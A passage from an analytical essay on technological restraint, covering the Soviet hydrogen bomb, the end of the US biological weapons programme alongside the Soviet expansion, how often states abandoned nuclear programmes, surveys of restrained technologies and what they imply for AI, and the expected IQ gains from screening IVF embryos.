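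Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned about the compression by studying debris from the 1955 Soviet test, debris the United States had given them. Vannevar Bush, the wartime science administrator, had seen how much American scientists learned from the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb, and he expected the Russians to learn as much from Mike. But Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Soviets had used the information.

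The Soviet archives suggest that Soviet scientists did not get the two-stage idea from the Americans. Wellerstein and Geist found the first record of it in a short memo of January 1954 by Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich. The memo's sketch shows a fission bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. The Sloika's main weakness was that chemical explosives could not compress it enough, so using a fission bomb instead was a natural next step. Even after their own design was ready, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have claimed credit for the idea if they could, because that would have discredited Sakharov.

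Soviet designers also spent much of 1954 and 1955 trying to enlarge the Sloika, which would be odd if they had found a better design by analyzing debris from the November 1952 test. After a Russian journal published a translation of the Hirsch and Mathews article, three Soviet weapons scientists gave their own history in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). The Soviets later claimed that they had bungled their analysis of the fallout, though outsiders cannot check this.

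A rival account starts with Fuchs. In May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent for using a fission bomb's radiation to compress fusion fuel, though not in the final two-stage form. According to *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018), a former Soviet intelligence officer said at a 1996 conference that he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948. If so, the Soviets had an important part of the solution for nearly six years before they used it, and the Americans, who had the patent from the start, took almost five. This suggests that obtaining a rival's idea doesn't help much until someone sees how to use it.

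De Geer also heard a story in which the Americans learned from the Soviets. Arnold Kramish, who had worked on American atomic intelligence, believed that Ulam got his idea from reports of Soviet experiments with magnetic compression. This is one man's belief, reported second-hand, and is no better supported than the fallout theory.

Mike may still have encouraged the Soviets even if it taught them nothing about the design. Its ten-megaton explosion showed that bombs far larger than the Sloika were possible. York thought that this knowledge, together with the information in the fallout, had probably saved the Soviets some years. It is hard to say how much the knowledge alone contributed, because Soviet designers already wanted megaton bombs and at first expected to get them by enlarging the Sloika.

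### Which premises held

Unlike Germany in 1942, the Soviet Union was able and willing to build the weapon. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs were right about that. The committee's majority was too hopeful in doubting that the Soviets would have one within a decade, since they had a two-stage bomb in six years.

It is still unknown how soon the Soviets would have had the hydrogen bomb without an American programme. The case for building it did not depend on that date alone, because the American choice also affected when the first such bomb appeared anywhere. Even if holding back had not stopped the Soviets, it would have delayed the first test of a two-stage bomb until the autumn of 1955 in York's worst case, about three years after Mike. It is unclear whether anyone would have used those three years to reach an agreement. Sakharov's view of Stalin gives little reason for optimism, at least for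 the period before Stalin's death in March 1953.

From the spring of 1954 until November 1955, the Soviet Union lived through an American monopoly. The United States had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry, while the Soviets had no two-stage bomb and far fewer weapons of any kind. The United States did not attack, and the Soviets did not surrender. The Joint Chiefs had called the reverse situation intolerable, although the United States would have faced it with a much larger arsenal than the Soviets had. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but to defend the Chiefs' judgement, one has to assume that Soviet leaders would have exploited a monopoly much more ruthlessly than Eisenhower did. Strauss assumed something similar in his remark about atheists, but the remark is not evidence for it.

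Fermi and Rabi's idea of a mutual pledge was also never tried. In 1952 Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone the Mike test and seek an agreement with the Soviets to hold no more tests. He thought each side would immediately detect a violation by the other. Sakharov's objection applies less clearly to this proposal than to a unilateral renunciation, since the United States could have resumed testing as soon as the Soviets broke the agreement. The test went ahead three days before the presidential election. Bush testified in 1954 that it had been a "grave error" to conduct it without first trying for an agreement.

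## The United States gives up biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, as Oppenheimer's majority had urged Truman to do with the hydrogen bomb. Three years later Soviet leaders signed a treaty banning such weapons, having just approved what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest programme of its kind. The Soviets were doing far more than Americans knew, whereas in the races for the atomic bomb and the long-range missile, the enemy had been doing less than Americans feared.

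### Why Nixon stopped

The American programme began in 1943, alongside British and Canadian ones. Its official purpose in the early years was to deter a germ attack and retaliate if deterrence failed. Its scientists selected strains of bacteria and viruses for virulence and hardiness. They also tried to obtain strains that resisted antibiotics or got past vaccines, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the US Congress by an arms-control scholar. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale.

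In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review of germ and gas weapons in a memo that has since been declassified (U.S. Department of State, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). Nixon later said that there had been no such review in over 15 years (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out the options on 10 November.

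Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would give up all biological warfare and limit its research to defence. He also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a ban on the use of gas and germs in war that the United States had never joined. By the end of 1972 the Army had destroyed its germ weapons, with American and foreign reporters watching.

The United States gave up biological weapons partly because they "lacked military usefulness" (quoted in Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a commander cannot control the wind that carries them. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs of its own to deter one. Oppenheimer's committee had used much the same reasoning to argue that the United States could rely on atomic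 bombs for deterrence and did not need the Super.

Issues in Science and Technology suggests that officials also feared poorer states would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By renouncing the weapons, Nixon told those states that they were not worth the effort. The magazine calls that message misleading, given the field trials. It adds that criticism of the use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam probably influenced him too.

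The fear of cheap imitations reverses the usual argument that holding back only changes who builds a weapon. The United States had a huge nuclear arsenal and little to gain from a weapon that many others could make, and its own research showed them how. Joy later cited the case for this reason. But the case has limited application to other technologies, because Nixon gave up a powerful weapon he could do without, and few governments deciding whether to build something new can forgo it so easily.

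### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had ended its own programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Negotiators had always discussed them alongside chemical weapons, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then agreed on the wording with the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining and transferring biological weapons. Leitenberg points out that the American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

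Work on germ weapons gives other countries no obvious warning, unlike a hydrogen bomb test. Their makers can test the weapons on a remote island and grow the germs in a factory that looks like a drug plant.

### What the Soviet Union built

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), largely from interviews with scientists who had worked in it. The main military documents are still secret. Leitenberg testified that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed.

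According to Zilinskas, a top-secret 1971 edict gave military biotechnology a high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that reported to the armed forces. Soviet industry already grew microbes to make drugs and protein, which gave Biopreparat a believable cover.

*Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of serving as Biopreparat's first deputy chief, describes a secret network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for a major war with the United States and could have started producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order.

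The new programme's main purpose was to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier or more resistant to treatment. By 1990 its scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, although the germs in the stockpile were still ordinary strains. Medium bombers would have sprayed the germs or dropped them in bomblets. These bombers could reach Alaska but not the rest of the mainland United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of the germ-carrying intercontinental missile that others had reported. That left Europe and China as the likely targets, and many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China.

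In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages, and dozens of people died. The army closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. Foreign governments had reason to be suspicious, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

They learned much more in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. Over the next two years American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied that it existed.

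In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, publicly admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. He promised to close it but left its commanders in their jobs. In September Russia agreed to let American and British officials into its military laboratories, then drew out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. After Vladimir Putin took over in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed the work had been purely defensive.

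### Did American restraint cause the expansion?

The case for blaming Nixon for the Soviet expansion is weaker when viewed over a longer timeline, even though the expansion began within about two years of his announcement.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | No programme | Orders work on biological weapons |
| 1943 | Begins its programme | Programme continues |
| August 1967 | Programme continues | Secret decree calls for preparations to match the American programme |
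| November 1969 | Nixon ends the programme | Some officers doubt that their own is useful |
| 1970 to mid-1971 | Army destroys weapons while a double agent claims that work continues | A leading scientist urges a larger programme |
| End of 1971 | Destruction continues | Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the treaty | Signs the treaty |

Leitenberg says that no other country had a biological weapons programme when the Soviet one started in 1928. Other countries' work later contributed a good deal to its growth. In 1945 the Red Army captured scientists from Japan's germ-warfare unit in Manchuria. Soviet officials also read what Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, published on the subject after the war. Some of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that his work was the main reason for the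 Soviet build-up in the 1950s.

The 1967 decree came from the same kind of imitation. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, it reviewed evidence of a large and successful American programme and called for the Soviet Union to prepare accordingly. Garthoff found only a reference to the decree in the index of still-closed files, so historians cannot check the details. If he is right, the Soviet leadership was reacting to American weapons work two years before Nixon stopped it.

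The decree seems to have achieved little at first. One scientist recalled that the Soviet command considered ending the programme in the late 1960s because it was producing so little. Some senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case. Unilateral restraint therefore had some chance of working.

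The officers lost the argument largely because of Yefim Smirnov and Yuri Ovchinnikov. Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, had believed in biological weapons for decades. Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious chemist, wanted money for modern biology. Soviet genetics was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theories displaced it. In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Most of the former weapons scientists agreed that he did more than anyone else to win over the leadership, and several thought he had little personal interest in the weapons.

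Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed an American threat to point to. They could argue that the United States had moved its programme into universities and private companies, and the Soviet officials who visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 showed no sign of being reassured. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that American work continued and that they had to keep up. Zilinskas is sure that intelligence chiefs with access to the raw reports knew this was false, but they may not have told anyone else. Much of the Soviet disbelief may therefore have been useful to the people who encouraged it.

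Some of the false information came from the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading claims about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. By then, according to what Pasechnik heard from colleagues, Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee his memo in favour of the weapons.

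How much harm this did is uncertain. The 2012 book, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists. The Central Committee papers he had seen do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Both claims can be true, since Soviet leaders might have made more anthrax because of the deception and still have broken the treaty without it.

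American restraint may also have encouraged the Soviet Union by making the United States easier to surprise, since it had closed its own programme and trusted a treaty. Zilinskas argues that surprise was part of the Soviet programme's appeal, because an enemy cannot prepare for weapons it does not know about. But if the Americans had continued, Smirnov could have cited a real threat instead of an invented one, and the Soviet military, which habitually copied American technology, would have had more to copy. The expansion probably did not depend on Nixon's decision. The United States might have had a better chance of preventing it if the Soviet doubters could have proved that the Americans had stopped.

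### What the United States lost and gained

The Soviet Union already had biological weapons in 1969, so American restraint did not delay its acquiring them. Earlier American work had clearly helped the Soviets. Leitenberg says that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Pentagon also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and again in 1972, and the Soviets apparently copied them. Nixon could stop adding to this material, but the Soviets could still use what was already available.

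The United States was therefore without biological weapons for about twenty years while its main enemy had a large and growing supply. It lost no war because of this. It also made no known concessions, partly because Soviet leaders could not have threatened anyone with the weapons without admitting that they were violating the treaty. Zilinskas notes that by keeping the programme secret, they gave up whatever deterrent value it might have had.

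Part of this was luck. Zilinskas thinks the NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack, and in a European war germs could have done terrible harm to troops, civilians and farm animals. But an American stockpile would not have protected them. It would only have given the United States another way to retaliate, when it already had nuclear weapons. Vaccines and detectors would have helped, and Nixon's decision allowed work on both.

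By the earlier accounting, replacement was certain and no time was gained, which is about the worst result possible for holding back. Stopping could still be the better choice because the United States gave up little and lost little by being the only one without the weapons.

It is harder to establish whether Nixon's renunciation also discouraged other countries. Most have not pursued biological weapons, but many had little interest to begin with. Germany, Italy and Poland had no offensive programmes when the Second World War began, long before the renunciation. Despite it, Iraq and South Africa ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Still, the weapons spread much less than expected by people who feared a poor man's atomic bomb. Leitenberg found virtually no proliferation even after the collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists short of money.

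### Suspected programmes today

The American government publishes its suspicions in an annual report. The U.S. Department of State released *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) in April of that year. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department was concerned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran might not comply with the convention. The department also said that China's military had continued research in 2024 on germs and toxins with possible military uses, partly with the help of artificial intelligence.

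These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and the convention still has no inspectors to check them. Research is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, because scientists have to grow a germ to develop a vaccine against it. The three Russian military institutes at the centre of the old Soviet programme were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Four suspects is few for a treaty that almost every country has joined, but foreign governments did not know the size of the Soviet programme until people who had worked in it told them.

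## How often states stop: nuclear programmes and wider surveys

A few famous cases cannot show how often governments stop, because people tend to remember those with dramatic consequences. Nuclear weapons allow a better estimate because scholars have tried to list every state that ever considered building them, including those that gave up early and quietly.

### Counting nuclear programmes

Early forecasts of how many states would build nuclear weapons were far too high. According to *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010), American intelligence in 1957 named ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada and Japan, and thought Sweden would probably produce its first weapons in about 1961. Many forecasters expected 20 to 25 nuclear states within a few decades, but only nine states have the weapons today. According to *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2023), the forecasts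 were wrong partly because many forecasters did not distinguish states that could build a bomb from states that wanted one. Arthur Compton and Lewis Strauss had reasoned in much the same way about a single enemy.

How many states stopped depends on what counts as starting. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, counted 36 states with "nuclear weapons activities", a figure that Potter cites. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, list 27 states. They leave out wartime Germany and Japan, and Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it would acquire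 the bomb but does not seem to have considered investing in the technology.

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now and South Africa. If each count includes all ten, the results are:

| Count | States | Never acquired weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Schmidt: weapons activities | 36 | 26 | 72% |
| Bleek: explored a programme | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Monteiro and Debs: explored or pursued weapons | 27 | 17 | 63% |
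| Bleek: launched a programme | 17 (or 16) | 7 (or 6) | 41% (or 38%) |

Most states that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them, but most of those that launched a weapons programme did. States most often held back when they had little to give up by stopping. A rival with a funded programme is therefore much more likely to finish than one that has the scientists but is still only studying the option.

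A state can also fail to get the bomb without choosing to stop. Of the 17 states in Monteiro and Debs's list that never acquired nuclear weapons, 15 had ended their efforts, while Iran's and Syria's had no end date. Israel bombed a Syrian facility in 2007, and Iraq's effort ended in 1991, the year it lost the Gulf War. Taiwan stopped in 1977 under American pressure, started again ten years later and stopped again in 1988. Australia, Iran and Yugoslavia also appear in the list twice because each stopped and later restarted.

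Some states did start nuclear weapons programmes because a rival had. China's bomb of 1964 led Australia to resume its work and Taiwan to begin. When President Nasser learned in 1959 that Israel was pursuing a bomb, he insisted that Egypt must have one too. None of these three states built a bomb, but Pakistan, whose main adversary was India, did. A study of 13 countries that Potter helped to run found little reason to think that one state's acquisition would be enough to make most others follow. Its findings were specialists' forecasts for the following ten years, so they are weaker evidence than the record of which states built weapons.

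The United States had the bomb before any of the states on Monteiro and Debs's list gave up, so their decisions affected only whether they themselves would have nuclear weapons, not whether such weapons would exist. The counts are therefore good evidence that many governments thought they could accept coming second, but much weaker evidence about how a leader would decide whether to introduce a weapon that nobody has, a decision the United States made in 1942 and again in 1950.

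### Why so many went without

In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite mainly credits the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged other governments to give up their nuclear programmes or keep them limited. American protection is a common explanation for restraint in Japan and much of Europe. However, Potter reports the political scientist Etel Solingen's finding that security guarantees played no part when Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil reversed course.

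Another explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It lets the five states that already had the bomb keep it for the time being, while all other members agree not to acquire it in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides inspectors for the treaty, whereas the biological weapons treaty has none. Van der Meer considers the NPT the most important success against the spread of the bomb. Solingen found that most of the choices she studied came before the state ratified the treaty. An earlier analysis by Bleek, which Potter also cites, found that members were as likely as other states to start a programme but less likely to complete it.

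Müller and Schmidt put more weight on changing norms. The share of the world's states with weapons activities fell after 1960, and they link this partly to a 1961 United Nations resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for a treaty against the spread of the bomb. They argue that states that became independent later saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good citizen of the world. But the share would have fallen anyway, because dozens of new states were being founded and most were too poor to build a bomb. The argument is more convincing for the older states that ended existing programmes.

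Whichever explanation is right, few of these governments held back entirely alone. Most had inspectors watching their neighbours, suppliers refusing to sell sensitive equipment, or a superpower that would punish them for going ahead.

### Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

Monteiro and Debs date Sweden's effort from 1954 to 1969. Sweden was neutral and, by their measure, had about one-fiftieth the power of the Soviet Union, the enemy it feared. Its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. The government put off the decision for years while allowing research to continue, and in 1968 it signed the NPT. Sweden's long postponement fits Henry Smyth's view that holding back is easier to reverse than a full-speed programme.

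Monteiro and Debs classify the United States as Sweden's informal ally, so Swedish leaders may have expected American help in a war. Such an expectation cannot fully explain why small neutral states stopped, because Switzerland stopped in the same year and had no nuclear ally under the same classification. No rival built nuclear weapons in Sweden's place. The Soviet Union had possessed them since 1949, and none of Sweden's Nordic neighbours appears in the list.

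South Africa went much further before it stopped. It had its first weapon by about 1979 and later dismantled a half-dozen, as Knox and Squassoni (2021) note. F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he became president in 1989, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and he told the public about the bombs only in 1993. The usual explanation, which Connecticut Public (2017) repeats, is that the threat went away. Monteiro and Debs identify that threat as Soviet-backed Angola. By their measure, South Africa was about seven times as powerful as Angola, so its need for a bomb depended mostly on the Soviet Union, and the Cold War was ending.

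Many observers have also suspected that South Africa's white minority government did not want its black successors to inherit the weapons. If so, it gave them up not to make the world safer but because it expected to lose power and would rather nobody had them than a successor it distrusted. Destroying them worked because South Africa was the only African state that had any. No rival took its place, and Libya, which had begun its own effort in 1970 with the United States as its adversary, gave up in 2003.

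Argentina and Brazil look like the best example of rivals stopping together. Both had refused to join the NPT and ran secret uranium-enrichment programmes from the late 1970s. In 1984 the Brazilian air force proposed a nuclear explosion for March 1985, just before the return to civilian rule. President Figueiredo refused because he feared the international reaction and saw no gain in security.

The two countries then built trust in stages. In late 1985 their new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, set up a joint committee on nuclear policy. From 1987 they visited each other's previously restricted nuclear sites. In November 1990 their successors signed a declaration renouncing nuclear tests and promising a mutual inspection agreement. The following year the countries created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian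 ones.

Monteiro and Debs doubt that Argentina and Brazil were in a nuclear arms race. They found little if any evidence that either country feared the other would build a bomb, and they think both mainly wanted independence in nuclear technology. The two governments had coordinated their opposition to non-proliferation treaties since the 1960s. In 1973 Argentina chose a Canadian reactor over a German offer that included advanced enrichment technology, an odd choice for a government determined to build a bomb. The historian Carlo Patti, whom Monteiro and Debs quote, concluded that Brazil wanted the ability to build a bomb without building one.

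On that reading, Argentina and Brazil were never in a prisoner's dilemma, though the inspections may have prevented one. Alfonsín worried about how Argentina's programme looked to Brazil, and it is hard to tell from outside what a secret enrichment plant is for. Some Brazilian officers did want an explosive device, and the military proposed one again in 1990. With inspectors on both sides, neither government had to guess whether the other's officers had persuaded their government to build one. Neither country built a bomb, nor did any other state in Latin America.

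### Maas's list and the AI Impacts project

Nuclear weapons are an unusual technology, since the materials are scarce and a treaty system exists to restrict them. Matthijs Maas describes a broader working list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. The list includes actors who decided alone, actors who coordinated with each other and actors who had restraint imposed on them. Maas subjectively rates each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to artificial general intelligence. He says many of the cases still need much further investigation.

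The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Edward Teller planned ten-gigaton bombs, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early computer network. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

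AI Impacts, a research group, has a narrower project on what it calls resisted technological temptations. A case qualifies only if concern for others, such as ethical objections or risks to distant people, overcame a strong incentive to pursue a technology. Harm that the decision-maker would soon suffer doesn't count. That rule would exclude Germany's 1942 decision, which Albert Speer made for practical reasons. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and many it hasn't, from airships to human genetic engineering.

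The researcher Jeffrey Heninger carried out the three studies, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, by the group's account. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity had cut costs by a constant fraction. Once companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply and safely.
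- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might offset global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with benefits about a thousand times as large. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, which nobody can do without experiments.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

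AI Impacts' main lesson is that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulations back them up. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its existence as well as a fine. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them when something they approve goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well. Disasters such as Fukushima strengthen opposition to a technology for decades.

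Norms can also depend on a few people. Scientists largely avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

The group's own main doubt is whether anyone was tempted. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer could not have collected most of it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no power company can sell. The size of the temptation is also uncertain. In one of its two accounts, the group values the nuclear power that countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while in the other it mentions tens of billions.

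The studies also don't test whether norms can outweigh fear of an enemy, which matters for the replacement argument. Italy's restraint did leave nuclear reactors to France, but France could not use cheap electricity to dominate Italy. No country had to fear that a rival's challenge trials would leave it defenceless either. The studies therefore show only that norms can outweigh profit when coming second costs money. Soviet biological weapons, which AI Impacts itself mentions, suggest that a government that fears an enemy may break the norm in secret.

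### Missing cases and false ones

Maas lists 160 candidate cases of restraint, but to work out how often restraint happens, we would also need to know how many comparable technologies people could have built, including all those they did build. The rate is easier to work out for nuclear weapons because the technology is the same in every case and the number of states is known.

The lists probably miss many cases. An abandoned proposal may leave only a classified memo, or no record at all if an engineer never mentioned the idea. Maas therefore thinks his survey may be an underestimate. The nuclear counts have the same weakness, since a government that briefly explored the bomb in secret has little reason to say so.

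Other errors make restraint look more common than it was. A project that failed for technical reasons can be mistaken for one that people gave up out of restraint. Maas admits that in some of his cases the technology seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and costly, so it is hard to say how much caution contributed to the decision to drop them. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to relay radio signals, but the United States released the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary.

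Some entries involve no decision to hold back. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Other entries depend on a disputed explanation. Maas attributes the slow start of the Soviet missile force to political infighting, but according to the American estimate of September 1961, the problem was the missile itself. He also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers kept their guns throughout.

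Electric cars show how hard it is to settle such questions. They sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and dreamed of touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of the essay, replied that batteries were the more likely reason, since the energy they could store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Better batteries explain much of the recent revival but don't show what buyers wanted in 1910. Still, the effect is large enough that the burden of proof falls on those who favour the cultural explanation.

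Nobody knows how large either error is, so they may not cancel out. Maas's conclusion that restraint happened more often than people at the time expected is best supported for nuclear weapons, where both the forecasts and the results are on record.

### Features that made restraint easier

Maas links past unilateral restraint to a few features of the technologies. They took a long time to develop, the reward was uncertain, and there was no profitable product along the way. One institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Each of these features makes it less likely that another developer will take over when one stops. If nothing can be sold until development is finished, few rivals can afford to continue, and if one institution controls the field, its decision to stop may end the work.

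In 2022, Maas thought that AI had these features only weakly or not at all, and that it also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. Several companies are competing to develop frontier models, and they fund the work by selling access to each generation. The polls and open letters that Roussel and colleagues cite suggest that public aversion may have grown since 2022, but it would have to be strong enough to change what companies and governments do. Maas still saw some opportunities for lawyers and governments, such as redirecting investment in computer hardware to make dangerous lines of research harder to pursue.

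AI Impacts is also cautious about applying its cases to AI. The geoengineering taboo worked on a small, young field, whereas many researchers have already built careers in AI. Companies can also expect to keep more of the profits from AI than from clean air. If powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track, the experience of nuclear power becomes more relevant. But a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. The world may also be able to tolerate fewer failures with AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, in which case even a norm as strong as the one against unlicensed reactors would not be enough.

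## Choosing and editing embryos for intelligence

One biological form of intelligence augmentation is already on sale. Since 2025, American companies have offered to forecast the intelligence of embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one of them, Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks. Editing an embryo's genes is a different and riskier technique, and the first scientist to announce the birth of edited babies went to prison. In 2013 some people feared that China was about to breed for intelligence. They applied the same reasoning about rivals that people had applied to bombs and missiles.

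### How a score ranks embryos

Intelligence is polygenic, meaning that thousands of genetic variants each influence it very slightly. To build a predictor, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which uses DNA and test results from a large group of people to estimate how strongly each common variant is associated with higher or lower results. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries. A laboratory can calculate the score from a few cells of an embryo, and the parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb.

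According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, polygenic scores can be useful for populations but are less useful for predicting what will happen to an individual. Some of what they measure isn't biological. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that people with similar genes also tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A variant can therefore be associated with high test results because the families that carry it are better off. That association doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same family. Parents need to know how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Scores also work badly for people who are missing from the original data, mainly those without European ancestry.

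### What the best of ten is worth

If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos, the expected gain over picking one at random is roughly

i(n) × r × s

Here i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), r is the predictor's correlation with the trait among siblings, and s is the trait's standard deviation among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, s is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or about 10.6.

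For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. With r at 0.3, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points. Five embryos would give 3.7 points and a hundred would give 8, so additional embryos soon add little. A better predictor helps more, because doubling r doubles the gain.

These are averages, so any one family may be disappointed. With ten embryos and r at 0.3, the chosen child would score higher than an unselected sibling only about 63% of the time. Transfers can also fail, and if each embryo has a 50% chance of becoming a baby, parents often end up with their second or third choice. The expected gain then falls from about 5 points to 3.6.

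Published estimates vary widely, mostly because they assume different predictors. The last column of the table below shows the r each estimate would need if s is 10.6.

| Estimate for the best of ten embryos | Gain in IQ points | Value of r needed |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, with the predictors of 2019 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 6 | 0.37 |
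| Nucleus Genomics, company claim of 2026 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Ceiling in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 | 0.55 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 11.5 | 0.71 |

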